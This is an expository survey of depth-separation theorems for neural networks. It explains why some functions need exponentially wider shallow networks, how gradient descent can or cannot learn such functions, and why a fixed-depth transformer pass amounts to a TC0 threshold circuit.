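A hidden unit in the first layer computes a function of one weighted sum of the inputs, so its output varies along one direction and is constant in every perpendicular direction. A depth-2 network is a sum of such functions, one for each hidden unit. A radial function, by contrast, depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so it varies equally in all directions.

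A network with two hidden layers can easily approximate a radial function. The first hidden layer approximates the square of each coordinate, and the squares add up to the squared distance from the origin. The second hidden layer then approximates a function of that single number.

*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) proves that approximating some functions takes exponentially more width with one hidden layer than with two. For every large enough input dimension d, the paper constructs a nearly radial function and a distribution of inputs. A depth-3 network of width on the order of d^(19/4) computes the function, but every depth-2 network of width at most c·e^(cd) has an average squared error of at least c, where c is a positive constant.

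Their proof uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a combination of waves. Each wave corresponds to a point that lies in the wave's direction from the origin, at a distance equal to its frequency. Each hidden unit varies along only one direction, so it needs only waves in that direction, and its transform lies on a line through the origin. The transform of a depth-2 network with N hidden units therefore lies on N such lines.

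Eldan and Shamir chose an input distribution with density φ², where φ is a function whose Fourier transform equals 1 inside a certain ball and 0 outside it. The average squared error between a network f and a target g then equals the squared distance between fφ and gφ, and the Fourier transform preserves that distance. Multiplying f by φ spreads each point of f's transform over a ball, which thickens the N lines into N tubes. The transform of fφ is zero outside these tubes.

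In high dimensions the tubes cover very little. On a sphere whose radius is twice a tube's, one tube covers the points within 30 degrees of its axis. In 50 dimensions that is about 2 × 10^−16 of the surface, so a trillion tubes cover at most about 0.02% of it. If gφ is radial, its transform is spread evenly over all directions, and the network misses nearly all of the transform beyond that radius.

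A substantial part of the target's transform must also lie that far out, because the tubes overlap near the origin and cover everything there. Eldan and Shamir therefore divide a range of distances of order √d into thin shells, with the number of shells proportional to d². Their function is +1 or −1 on each shell, except where φ is nearly zero. At least a quarter of each shell's squared size is at high frequencies. If the signs are random, the interactions between shells cancel on average, so some choice of signs preserves this quarter for the whole function. Smoothing the jumps then allows a depth-3 network to compute the function.

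The proof works for any weights in the depth-2 network, and for threshold gates and sigmoids as well as ReLUs. No one has yet proved the corresponding theorem for threshold circuits.

However, the distribution has a very heavy tail. The probability that an input lies farther than r from the origin falls only like 1/r, so the average distance is infinite. Safran notes that one can't simply cut off the tail, because a ReLU network with huge weights may have nearly all of its error there.

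### Shorter proofs with limited weights

Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, gave a much shorter proof for depth-2 networks with weights up to 2^d. The input is two random unit vectors in d dimensions, and the target is sin(πd³z), where z is their inner product. A depth-2 network needs 2^Ω(d log d) hidden units to approximate this target, while polynomial width is enough at depth 3.

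Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, adapted the method to inputs whose d coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. Their target function is sin(4π√d·‖x‖²), where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. For a small fixed error and weights of order d, a depth-3 network needs width at most of order d^(7/2), but a depth-2 network needs width at least of order 2^(d/4)/d². They verified the theorem in Lean.

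The proof splits each function into polynomial parts of increasing degree. The target oscillates so fast that a fixed share of its squared size lies in parts of degree d or higher. Since the target is radial, only the radial part of a hidden unit, which is the unit's average over all rotations, can help match it. Averaging the degree-n part over rotations keeps only a fraction K_n of its squared size, where K_n is the average n-th power of one coordinate of a random unit vector.

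For n = d, this fraction is 2^(1−d), or about 2 × 10^−15 in 50 dimensions. A unit of limited size can therefore match almost none of the target's high-degree part. With very large weights, even this small fraction could matter, so the proof needs a limit on the weights.

### Steepness, distance and accuracy

All these targets are steep. For example, the slope of the sine function in the Gaussian result can reach about 1,250 at a typical input in 50 dimensions. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, asked whether the gap comes from the number of dimensions or from this steepness.

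Dividing a steep target function by its Lipschitz constant makes it gentler, but the lower bound then applies only to proportionally smaller errors. Stretching the input space also makes the target gentler, but it moves the inputs farther from the origin. A fair comparison therefore has to hold fixed the Lipschitz constant, the error and how far the inputs can be from the origin.

Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, compared earlier results for functions whose Lipschitz constant does not depend on the input dimension d, with most inputs within distance 1 of the origin. Under these conditions, Daniely's bound applies only to errors of order d^−3 or less, and Eldan and Shamir's only to errors of order d^−5 or less. In 50 dimensions, ignoring constants, these limits are 8 × 10^−6 and 3 × 10^−9.

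The 2019 paper proved that radial functions can't give an exponential gap when all three quantities are constants. Any radial function with Lipschitz constant 1 can be approximated to within ε throughout the unit ball by a depth-2 network of width exp(O(ε^−9·log(d/ε))), which is polynomial in d for fixed ε. But at ε = 0.1, the polynomial's degree is on the order of a billion, so a network of that width would be too large to build.

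*Depth separation beyond radial functions* (Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021) extends Eldan and Shamir's lower bound to oscillating functions that are not radial. The paper also proves that one hidden layer of polynomial width can match any deep network to within a fixed error on a region of constant radius, provided the deep network's weights stay below a constant in a suitable norm.

### A mild target on the unit ball

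In 2024, Safran and colleagues proved the first exponential gap with all three quantities constant. They built the target function from the inner product of two d-bit strings, the standard hard function for depth-2 threshold circuits with small weights.

The two strings together form a corner of a 2d-dimensional cube. To fit inside the unit ball, the cube must shrink until neighbouring corners are 1/(4√d) apart, which makes the inner product steep. The paper avoids this by adding 2d more coordinates, which give each corner a label at least 0.4 away from every other label. The inputs are then far enough apart for the target to have a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with d. Because the labels are assigned at random, a depth-2 network of limited size can't use them to find the answer. The paper then replaces each labelled corner with a tiny cube to make the distribution continuous.

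A depth-3 ReLU network of width 2d computes the target exactly on these inputs, with weights of order d. A depth-2 network whose weights are at most C needs width at least exp(Ω(d))/poly(C) to reach an average squared error of 1/400. For comparison, a network that always outputs 1/2 has an error of 1/4.

The circuit bound applies to circuits that are right on every input, but the network only has to be accurate on average. To bridge this gap, the proof replaces each pair of strings x and y with a longer, more random pair that has the same inner product. With random strings x′ and y′, and with all sums taken modulo 2,

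⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨x + x′, y + y′⟩ + ⟨x′, y′⟩ + ⟨x + x′, y′⟩ + ⟨x′, y + y′⟩.

The right-hand side is the inner product of two strings of length 4d. These strings vary randomly even if x and y contain only zeros. Random padding with inner product 0 and a random reordering of the positions make them behave almost like a uniformly random pair.

A network that is accurate on average is therefore accurate on average over the random versions of any single input. Averaging its output over many versions and then rounding gives the right answer for every input. This adds no layers, because the first layer's weights can absorb the bit flips and reordering, and the output unit can do the averaging. Replacing each unit with threshold gates then gives a depth-2 threshold circuit for inner product, and such a circuit must be exponentially large if its weights are limited.

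### Why the distribution matters

The inputs in that result cluster around exponentially many points. There would be no exponential gap if the inputs were uniformly distributed on a cube, because Hsu, Sanford, Servedio and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved in 2021 that a depth-2 network of polynomial width can then approximate every target function with a fixed Lipschitz constant to any fixed average error. According to the 2024 paper, such a network can do this with high probability even if its hidden units are random.

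A calculation with cosine waves shows why polynomial width is plausible. We can write the target on the cube [0, 1]^d as a sum of products of cosines, where k_i is the number of half-cycles along coordinate i. High-frequency waves are steep, so they can contribute only a little to the squared size of a function with Lipschitz constant 1. The waves with k_1² + … + k_d² ≤ 10 are enough to get an average squared error of 0.01.

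At most ten of the k_i can then be nonzero, so the number of products of cosines grows like d^10. Each product has at most ten cosines and equals a sum of at most 512 waves that each vary along one direction, which a single hidden layer can approximate. The growth is polynomial, but 50 inputs still give more than 10 billion products.

For targets this mild, an exponential gap between depths 2 and 3 therefore requires a distribution far from uniform. We can't tell from a function's steepness alone whether it needs the third layer.

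### Every pair of neighbouring depths

The methods above can't separate depth 3 from larger depths, which would take a different kind of target. Vardi and Shamir proved that, if the target and the distribution are both radial and meet some mild conditions, a depth-3 network of polynomial width can approximate any such target that a polynomial-size network of larger constant depth can.

In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran constructed a target function for every depth k ≥ 2 and number of inputs d ≥ 2. Each target takes values between 0 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A ReLU network of depth k + 1 and width O(d^4) computes it exactly. But under a particular input distribution, any ReLU network of depth k and width at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has an average squared error of at least 1/24, however large its weights are. This was the first proof of an exponential gap in width between ReLU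 networks of two fixed depths when the shallower one has depth 3 or more.

The construction starts with the tent-shaped function 1 − |x_1| on the cube where each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1. A network with no hidden layer computes only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The best such approximation to the tent is the constant 1/2, with an average squared error of 1/12.

The next function consists of 2^d tiny copies of the tent, one near each corner of a larger cube. The function after that consists of 2^d tiny copies of the second function, and so on. Each round of copying adds one hidden layer to the network that computes the function. That layer finds the nearest corner, subtracts its position from the input and magnifies the difference, which maps every tiny cube onto the full-sized one. The later layers then compute the previous function.

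A ReLU switches between inactive and active along a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a plane. A single hyperplane can pass through half the corners of a cube, so if the copies were placed exactly at the corners, a few units could bend the function inside a huge number of copies at once. Safran therefore shifts the corners slightly, so that no hyperplane passes through more than d of them, and makes the tiny cubes small enough that no hyperplane passes through more than d of the cubes either.

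The deep network has to undo these shifts with one hidden layer, so the shifts must follow a rule that is easy to compute. Safran picks on the order of d³ random subsets of the coordinates. For each subset, the network uses 2d ReLUs to compute whether the number of the corner's negative coordinates in that subset is odd or even. The shift is a fixed weighted sum of these parities. Computing it takes O(d⁴) units in total, which gives the width in the theorem.

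### A layer collapses

For the lower bound, take d = 50 and k = 3. The target contains 2^50 (about 1.1 × 10^15) copies of the second function, each with 2^50 tents. Suppose a depth-3 network has a width of 5.6 trillion, the theorem's limit.

Each first-layer unit's hyperplane meets at most 50 of the outer cubes, and all these hyperplanes together meet at most a quarter of the cubes. In each of the other cubes, every first-layer unit is either active throughout or inactive throughout, so the first layer computes only weighted sums plus constants. It can then be merged into the second layer, which leaves a depth-2 network to approximate the second function.

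The same argument applies inside each of these cubes. The remaining hidden layer misses at least three quarters of the smaller cubes, where the whole network reduces to a weighted sum plus a constant and has an average squared error of at least 1/12 on a tent. The total error is therefore at least 3/4 · 3/4 · 1/12 = 3/64, slightly more than the 1/24 in the theorem. In general, a depth-k network of width w has an error of at least (1/12)·(1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1).

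A depth-4 network computes the target exactly with a width of at most a constant times 50^4 (6.25 million). The theorem doesn't specify the constant, but the number of random subsets used in the proof for d = 50 gives a width of about 71 million. The depth-3 network would therefore have to be at least about 80,000 times wider. With 30 or fewer inputs, the same calculation gives a depth-3 lower bound smaller than the depth-4 network's width, so the theorem doesn't show an advantage for depth 4.

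### Inputs at exponential distance

The cubes have to be small enough that no hyperplane meets too many of them. The coordinates of the shifted corners are fractions with denominators up to 2^O(d²), so several corners can come within about 2^−O(d³) of lying on a common hyperplane, and the cubes have to be smaller than that. A function that fits a complete tent inside such a cube is extremely steep.

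Safran stretches the input space until the target's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which moves every input to a distance of at least 2^(c(k−1)d³) from the origin, where c is a positive constant. With d = 50 and k = 3, (k − 1)d³ is 250,000. If c were 1, that distance would have about 75,000 digits, whereas the largest standard 64-bit floating-point number is about 10^308. Shrinking the inputs back to a normal size would make the target exponentially steep again.

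The theorem therefore shows that no general method can remove a layer from ReLU networks with only a polynomial increase in width, if it must work for real inputs of unlimited range or precision. Such a method might still exist from depth 3 upwards for inputs of ordinary size and functions of moderate steepness.

For k = 2, the theorem answers a question from the 2019 paper by Safran and colleagues by separating depth 3 from depth 2 with all inputs in a bounded region and no limit on the weights. Proving the same separation with inputs at polynomial distance is still an open problem.

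### What a tamer theorem would prove

Vardi and Shamir explained why a similar result for better-behaved inputs would be hard to prove at larger depths. Their reduction assumes that nearly all inputs lie within polynomial distance of the origin, that the distribution puts little weight on extremely thin regions, and that the target is usually polynomially bounded. If, under these conditions, networks of polynomial width can approximate the target at some fixed depth k′ but not at a smaller depth k ≥ 4, then some Boolean function has polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 3k′ + 1 but not of depth k − 2.

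| Depth k of the shallower ReLU network | What a separation from a larger fixed depth would prove |
|---|---|
| 3 | No major threshold-circuit result is known to follow |
| 4 | Some larger fixed depth is stronger than depth 2 for threshold circuits with unrestricted weights |
| 5 | Some larger fixed depth is stronger than depth 3 for threshold circuits |
| 6 or more | The same for depth k − 2, where the natural proofs barrier applies |

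The proof converts the depth-k′ ReLU network into one of depth 3k′ + 3 with polynomially bounded weights. The new network rounds the inputs to a grid, writes them in binary and does the original network's arithmetic on the bits. The layers between its first and last form a threshold circuit of depth 3k′ + 1. If a polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth k − 2 computed the same function as these middle layers, replacing them with it would give a ReLU network of depth k that approximates the target, which contradicts the assumption.

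Rounding could cause large errors, since the original network may be very steep in places. But along any line parallel to an axis, a network of constant depth and polynomial width has only polynomially many straight pieces. If its output is bounded, its steepest pieces must be short, so a random input rarely lands on or near one.

Safran's inputs violate the first assumption. With inputs at polynomial distance, each coordinate on the grid takes polynomially many values, and a few layers of polynomial width can convert them to binary. At exponential distance, a coordinate can have polynomially many binary digits. Extracting a low-order digit from a real number requires a function like the sawtooth, which no ReLU network of fixed depth and polynomial width can compute. So the hierarchy has no known consequences for threshold circuits.

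As a first step, Safran suggests separating depth 4 from depth 3 under Vardi and Shamir's conditions. That case may be easier because the reduction doesn't cover it.

### Exact computation on the cube

An exponential gap between depths 4 and 3 is possible without extreme distances or steepness if the network must match the target exactly. In the same August paper, Safran gives a function on the cube [−1, 1]^d, for d ≥ 3, with values from 0 to 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 2√d, or about 14 for 50 inputs. A depth-4 network of width O(d^4) computes it, but a depth-3 network needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer, or about 11 trillion for 50 inputs.

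The proof relies on a function that a network with one hidden layer can't represent. A ReLU with two inputs bends along a whole straight line, and its slope changes by the same amount everywhere on that line. The function max(0, x, y) bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin, and none of them continues past it. A depth-2 ReLU network of any width therefore can't represent this function exactly, even on an arbitrarily small region around the origin.

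Safran's target is a slightly distorted version of ReLU(1 − |x_1| − … − |x_d|), which has a similar corner at 2^(d−1) points. In a depth-3 network that computes the target, each of these points must lie on the hyperplane of some first-layer unit. Otherwise the first layer would compute only weighted sums plus constants near that point, and merging it with the second would give a depth-2 network that matches the corner, which is impossible. The distortion moves the points so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them, so the first layer needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units.

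This argument doesn't extend to approximation. A network with a small error near each corner doesn't have to reproduce the corner's exact shape, so the theorem leaves open whether a much narrower depth-3 network could approximate the function closely.

### The maximum of d numbers

The maximum of d real numbers is a more natural function to compute exactly. Three ReLUs can compute the maximum of two numbers, so a network can compute the maximum of d numbers by repeatedly taking maxima in pairs, which takes depth ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1. Depth 2 isn't enough for three numbers, for the same reason as with max(0, x, y). Hertrich and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that depth 3 isn't enough for five numbers.

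Bakaev and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a depth-3 network that computes the maximum of five numbers. Their general construction for d numbers has depth ⌈log₃(d − 2)⌉ + 2, which is 9 for a thousand numbers, compared with 11 for the tournament. Safran reports that Rueß and colleagues achieved depth 3 for up to ten numbers in July 2026, while the tournament needs depth 5 for ten. They also showed that depth 3 is enough for every continuous piecewise-linear function of up to nine variables.

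Nobody knows whether depth 3 is enough to compute the maximum of 11 numbers. Without restricting the network, theorists haven't proved that depth 3 is insufficient for even a single continuous piecewise-linear function. They have proved lower bounds on width, but those for the maximum are only polynomial.

In January 2026, Safran proved that a depth-k network for the maximum of d numbers needs a width of at least 0.1·d^(1 + 1/(2^(k−2) − 1)), for k between 3 and log₂ log₂ d. For 65,536 numbers, that is at least 429 million units at depth 3. At depth 4 it is at least 264,000, about four times the number of inputs.

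This proof also collapses the first layer. The maximum bends wherever the two largest inputs are equal, so the network has to handle every pair of inputs. If the first layer is too narrow to handle all the pairs, Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, guarantees a sizeable group of inputs in which the layer handles no pair. Setting all the other inputs to very negative values keeps each first-layer unit either active or inactive. The layer then merges with the next one, leaving a shallower network that computes the maximum of the group.

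Whether the network must be exact also matters for the maximum of d numbers. An earlier construction by Safran, Reichman and Paul Valiant approximates the maximum at depth 3 with a width of order d² (d² is 2,500 for 50 numbers). It reaches any desired average accuracy under a continuous distribution if the weights can be large enough.

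## Whether hard functions are typical and whether they can be learned

Each separation theorem gives one hard function or a special family of them. It doesn't show how many of the functions a deep network can compute are hard for a shallow one, or whether training would find them. How common hard functions are depends on the type of unit and on how the weights are chosen. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, provably fails on some of the hardest functions and succeeds on some that are less hard.

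### Networks that multiply

For one type of network, almost every function is hard. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, studied networks whose units compute weighted sums and products. The input is an image or similar object cut into N patches, with M features for each patch. Each hidden layer of the deep network computes weighted sums at every location and multiplies the results from neighbouring pairs of locations, so log₂ N hidden layers reduce the input to a single location. The shallow network has one hidden layer, in which each channel takes a weighted sum at every location and multiplies all N sums together.

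If the deep network's weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the shallow network needs at least r^(N/2) channels to match it. Here N is the number of patches, and r is the smaller of M, the number of features, and the number of channels in the deep network's first layer. With 64 patches, ten features and ten channels per layer, the deep network has about 12,600 weights, and the shallow one needs at least 10^32 channels.

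The proof compares ranks of matrices. Both networks compute a weighted sum of products, each multiplying one feature from every patch. The weights form a matrix with a row for every choice of features in the odd-numbered patches and a column for every choice in the even-numbered ones. Each channel of the shallow network adds a matrix of rank 1, so Z channels give rank at most Z. In the deep network, each of the N/2 pairs of patches in the first layer typically has a matrix of rank r, and multiplying the pairs together multiplies their ranks.

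If one choice of weights gives a hard function, almost every choice does. The matrix has high rank if some large enough square submatrix has a nonzero determinant, and that determinant is a polynomial in the network's weights. A polynomial that is nonzero for one choice of weights is nonzero for almost all choices.

This reasoning fails for ReLUs. If all the weights and constants entering the second hidden layer are negative, every unit in that layer outputs 0 and the network's output is constant. Such choices make up a positive fraction of all possible weights. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) calls the advantage of depth in product networks "exponential and complete", but says that extending the analysis to ReLUs is less immediate.

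Even for product networks, the theorem shows only that a smaller shallow network can't come arbitrarily close to the deep one, not how large the remaining error is. A full-rank matrix can be very close to a low-rank one, so a much smaller shallow network might still be accurate enough in practice.

### Random ReLU networks have few pieces

The graph of a deep ReLU network can have exponentially many straight pieces, but with random weights it usually has far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that the average number of pieces along a line segment grows in proportion to the total number of units, regardless of how the units are arranged in layers.

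A ReLU bends the graph wherever its weighted sum crosses a threshold set by its constant. To cross a random threshold many times, the sum has to swing repeatedly over a wide range, which requires steep slopes. If the slopes are moderate, each ReLU adds roughly the same number of bends per unit of length, whichever layer it is in.

A second paper by Hanin and Rolnick, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), extended the result to networks with d inputs. For a network with N units, where N is at least d, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)^d/d!, where T is a constant that doesn't depend directly on depth. For three hidden layers of 32 units, Hanin and Rolnick predict about 96 pieces along a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 regions on a plane. Piece counting allows at most 33³ = 35,937 pieces along a line.

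The theorem assumes that the slopes stay bounded on average and that the random constants don't cluster too tightly around any value. Standard initialisation meets these conditions if the network is much wider than it is deep. Telgarsky's sawtooth network violates the first condition because its slope doubles at every layer. The conditions may not still hold after training, although in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments the counts stayed within a small factor of their starting values.

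Whether a typical deep network is complicated depends on the distribution of its weights. *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) considers random networks whose units clip their weighted sum to lie between −1 and 1, and gives a lower bound on the average length of a curve of inputs after it passes through the layers. For width 32 and no constants added to the weighted sums, the bound grows by a factor of about 1.9 per layer when the weight variance is 16/32, and doesn't grow when the variance is 1/32.

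### Few pieces do not make a function shallow

The results for product networks and random ReLU networks are compatible because they concern different units and measure different things. Cohen and colleagues bound the size of a shallow network that matches the deep one as closely as desired. Hanin and Rolnick count pieces, and a function with few pieces can still be hard for a shallow network. One example is the target that Safran and colleagues built from inner product in 2024. For two 50-bit strings, its depth-3 network has two hidden layers of at most 100 units each, and therefore at most 101² = 10,201 pieces along any line. Yet a depth-2 network with limited weights needs exponential width to approximate this kind of target.

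*Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) gives more direct evidence that random networks of fixed depth are not exponentially hard to approximate. It proves that, for any fixed depth and error, a polynomial of constant degree can approximate a random fully connected network. A network with one hidden layer of polynomial width can in turn approximate that polynomial. However, at depth 3 and an error of 0.1, the exponent in the paper's bound on learning time exceeds 10^17, ignoring constant factors, so the result is about growth rates and doesn't provide a shallow network anyone could build.

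### When all the detail is fine

A deep network may be able to represent a function that gradient descent can't find. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) showed this with fractals, sets made of smaller copies of themselves. Its simplest example is the Cantor set, which starts as the interval from 0 to 1. Each round removes the middle third of every remaining interval, so 2^n intervals remain after n rounds. The task is to label points in these intervals as positive and points in the gaps as negative.

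A network of width 10 and depth 2n + 1 can classify the points without error if the positive points keep a small distance from the edges of the set. It folds the two halves of the set onto each other, then repeats the step at the next scale. A network with one hidden layer needs about 2^n units. For a fractal in d dimensions made of r copies at each scale, a network of depth t needs width at least (d/e)·r^(n/(td)), where e is about 2.72.

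How well a shallow network can approximate the labels depends on where the negative examples are. Suppose there are 50 rounds, and half the examples are negative and spread evenly over the rounds. A network that labels only the gaps from the first ten rounds as negative is then right on 60% of all examples. If the negative examples all lie in the smallest gaps instead, the same network is right on only 50%, which is no better than guessing.

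In the second case, gradient descent fails on the deep network too. A network of depth 101 and width 100 is more than large enough to represent the 50-round set. But Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's theorem implies that if the network starts with small random weights, its gradient at the start of training is exactly zero with probability at least 99%.

Before the last round, the remaining intervals have a total length of about 2 × 10^−9, so it is very unlikely that any of the network's 10,000 hidden units bends inside one of them. If none does, the network's graph is straight on every interval. The negative examples fill the middle third of each interval and the positive examples fill the outer thirds, so both groups have the same average position and their effects on the gradient of a straight line cancel.

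Training on a finite sample gives a gradient that isn't exactly zero, but the paper argues that such random deviations are very unlikely to lead to a good solution. The example is also extreme, since the smallest gaps are about 10^−24 wide, far too narrow for standard 64-bit numbers to resolve near 1. In experiments, deep networks did learn the labels when the negative examples were spread over all scales of a five-round fractal. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient-based training of a deep network will fail on any target for which shallow networks can barely beat guessing.

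### Better than chance

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of this conjecture. Under certain conditions, gradient descent can't learn a target with a network of any depth unless depth-3 networks can weakly approximate it, meaning that some depth-3 network beats a trivial predictor by at least 1 over a polynomial.

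At the start of training, a small change to one weight changes the network's output by an amount that varies smoothly with the input. Gradient descent adjusts the weight according to how well this smooth function correlates with the target. Wide enough depth-3 networks can approximate all such functions, so a target that correlates with none of those networks has almost no effect on these adjustments.

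If the labels of Telgarsky's sawtooth function alternate between +1 and −1 over 2^50 equal intervals, their correlation with any function whose slope is at most L is at most L/2^51. Malach and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can't learn the sawtooth even with a network deep enough to represent it.

Their theorem assumes exact gradients, a fixed number of inputs and differentiable units, so it doesn't cover ReLUs. The width of the depth-3 networks also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A similar theorem for training on one example at a time would need unproved assumptions, because Abbe and Sandon showed that this kind of training can in principle carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm.

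The paper also considers algorithms that access the data only through slightly inaccurate averages, a class that includes most methods used in practice. These algorithms can't learn inner product restricted to an unknown set of positions, although a small depth-3 network can compute it. They also can't learn the parity of an unknown set of bits, which a small depth-2 network can compute, so depth isn't always the obstacle.

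A shallow network weakly approximates a target even if it is right on only 51% of examples. Malach and colleagues point out that depth-2 networks apparently also weakly approximate the targets of Eldan and Shamir and of Daniely. The theorem therefore allows for learnable targets on which a shallow network does fairly well but can't reach high accuracy.

### Balls and cones

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, found a function that a depth-3 network can learn by gradient descent but a depth-2 network can't approximate efficiently. The function has d inputs and is 1 inside a ball around the origin, with a radius between 1 and 2, and 0 outside it. Their network has one hidden layer of fixed random units, and gradient descent trains only the output weights. The output then passes through a clipped ReLU, which is the difference of two ordinary ReLUs,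 so the network in effect has depth 3. It learns the function to any accuracy with polynomially many units, examples and steps. Without the final clipping, a network needs exponential width to get its average squared error below about 1/d⁴.

Ignoring constants, 1/d⁴ is 1.6 × 10^−7 for 50 inputs, so the separation applies only when the network must be extremely accurate. It also relies on a heavy-tailed distribution, like Eldan and Shamir's. Safran and Lee proved a second version for bounded inputs, in which gradient descent on a depth-2 network needs time exponential in roughly the smaller of d and 1/√ε to reach an error of ε. Their guarantee for the deeper network requires at least 12,000⁴ hidden units, or about 2 × 10^16, though they did not try to reduce the constants.

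Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, trained both hidden layers. Their target is ReLU(1 − ‖x‖), a cone that falls from 1 at the origin to 0 at distance 1. The first hidden layer feeds a single number to the second. The first layer's random weights point equally in all directions, so this number starts close to a multiple of ‖x‖. Training only has to keep it that way while the second layer learns how the output depends on ‖x‖. They proved that an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps learns the target in polynomial time with polynomially many units.

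No depth-2 network of polynomial width can match this, but the lower bound again requires a heavy-tailed distribution and very high accuracy, with errors of order 1/d⁶. The architecture also suits the target unusually well, since the target depends on only one number and the network passes only one number between its layers. These results prove that gradient descent can make use of an extra layer, but under conditions far from ordinary training.

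### Counting examples instead of units

Even with unlimited width, a shallow network can need more training data than a deep one. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) compares networks of depths 2 and 3 with no limit on width. At both depths, the learner looks for a network that fits the examples while keeping the sum of its squared weights small, a common way to avoid overfitting.

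In one learning problem, the inputs are two random unit vectors in d dimensions, and the target is a sawtooth function of their inner product. With depth-2 networks, the average squared error stays at 0.0001 or more unless the number of training examples is exponential in d. On the order of d^15/ε² examples are enough to reach an error of ε at depth 3, up to a factor that depends on the desired confidence.

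The depth-2 learner fails because it favors networks with small weights. With m examples, there is usually a depth-2 network that fits them all and whose squared weights sum to not much more than m. Any depth-2 network that comes close to the target everywhere needs exponentially large weights, however many units it has, so the learner chooses a network that only fits the examples.

For the same input distribution, if depth-2 learning needs only polynomially many examples, so does depth-3 learning, so there is no comparable separation in the other direction. However, the guarantee for depth 3 has no practical use, because d^15 is already about 3 × 10^25 when d = 50. The target also gets steeper as d grows. Parkinson and colleagues assume that the learner finds a network with nearly the smallest possible weights, but they do not show that gradient descent would find one.

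### Learning one level at a time

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for target functions that need more than three layers but can still be learned by training. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) reports that Dandi and colleagues introduced hierarchical targets in 2025 that deep networks learn by gradient descent from far fewer examples than any shallow model. The 2026 paper studies a related problem but replaces gradient descent with an explicit estimation step at each layer. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) considers synthetic data in which random rules expand a label into symbols and then expand those symbols again. Its proof chains together shallow learning problems, one for each level of the hierarchy.

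In both 2026 papers, learning succeeds because the target breaks down into simpler problems that the learner can solve one after another. In the settings that theory covers so far, a shallow network can usually do better than chance at predicting the functions that gradient descent finds, but this doesn't imply that a shallow network of practical width would be as accurate as the deep one. No theorem yet describes the functions that ordinary training finds on natural data, or the width a shallow network would need to match them.

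*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (July 2026) gives the largest difference in depth so far for targets that a network can provably learn through training. The inputs are d numbers, each +1 or −1. The targets, called hierarchical staircase functions, are sums of products in which the network can build each long product from shorter ones that also appear in the sum. With 64 inputs, one such function adds up the products of neighbouring pairs, then of groups of four, eight and so on, up to the product of all 64. A network trained one layer at a time learns these targets with polynomially many units, examples and steps.

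The lower bound applies to constant-depth networks with smooth enough units and a limit on how much each layer's weights can stretch its input. A polynomial of degree at most a power of log d can approximate any such network, but approximating the paper's hard target takes a degree of order √d.

The lower bound depends on the limit on the weights. Each product of +1s and −1s is a parity, and one hidden layer of k ReLUs can compute the parity of k bits. In the example with 64 inputs, each of the six levels therefore needs 64 ReLUs, and a depth-2 network with 384 hidden units computes the whole sum exactly. The weight limit rules out this construction as d grows, because the longest product uses d units with equal weights on the same d inputs, and such a layer stretches some input vectors by a factor proportional to d.

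## Transformers and problems believed to need many steps

A transformer passes every input through the same number of layers, whether the input is ten tokens (words or word fragments) long or a million. Theorists have proved that a single pass is a shallow computation. They believe, but haven't proved, that many ordinary problems have no shallow solution of polynomial size. Most known limits on transformers depend on both claims, so they are only as certain as the unproved one.

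### One pass is a threshold circuit

A transformer keeps a list of numbers at each position in the text, and the length of that list is the transformer's width. Each layer updates the list in two steps. In the attention step, each position computes a score for every position it has access to by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products. It exponentiates the scores, divides the results by their sum to get weights, and takes a weighted average of numbers from those positions. A small feedforward network then processes the list at each position separately.

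Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass through a fixed number of transformer layers is a TC0 circuit if every number has O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the text. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply, divide and add up n numbers. A number with c·log n bits has only n^c possible values, so a lookup table of polynomial size can store the exponential of each one. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of circuit layers with polynomially many gates. The proof does not rely on any unproved assumption.

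Making the transformer wider doesn't change this. If the width grows polynomially with n, the circuit has more gates in each layer, but the total number of gates is still polynomial and the number of layers stays the same. The same is true of padding, which adds filler tokens such as dots to the input and gives the network more positions to compute with in parallel.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, proved that padded transformers of fixed depth with logarithmic precision solve exactly the problems in TC0. This holds whether the width is constant or grows polynomially, and more precision doesn't help. Without padding, attention makes only about n² comparisons, which may be too few to simulate a circuit with n³ gates, so Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem gives only an upper limit. The newer result is also unconditional, though it requires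 that a program with very little memory can write out the network for each n.

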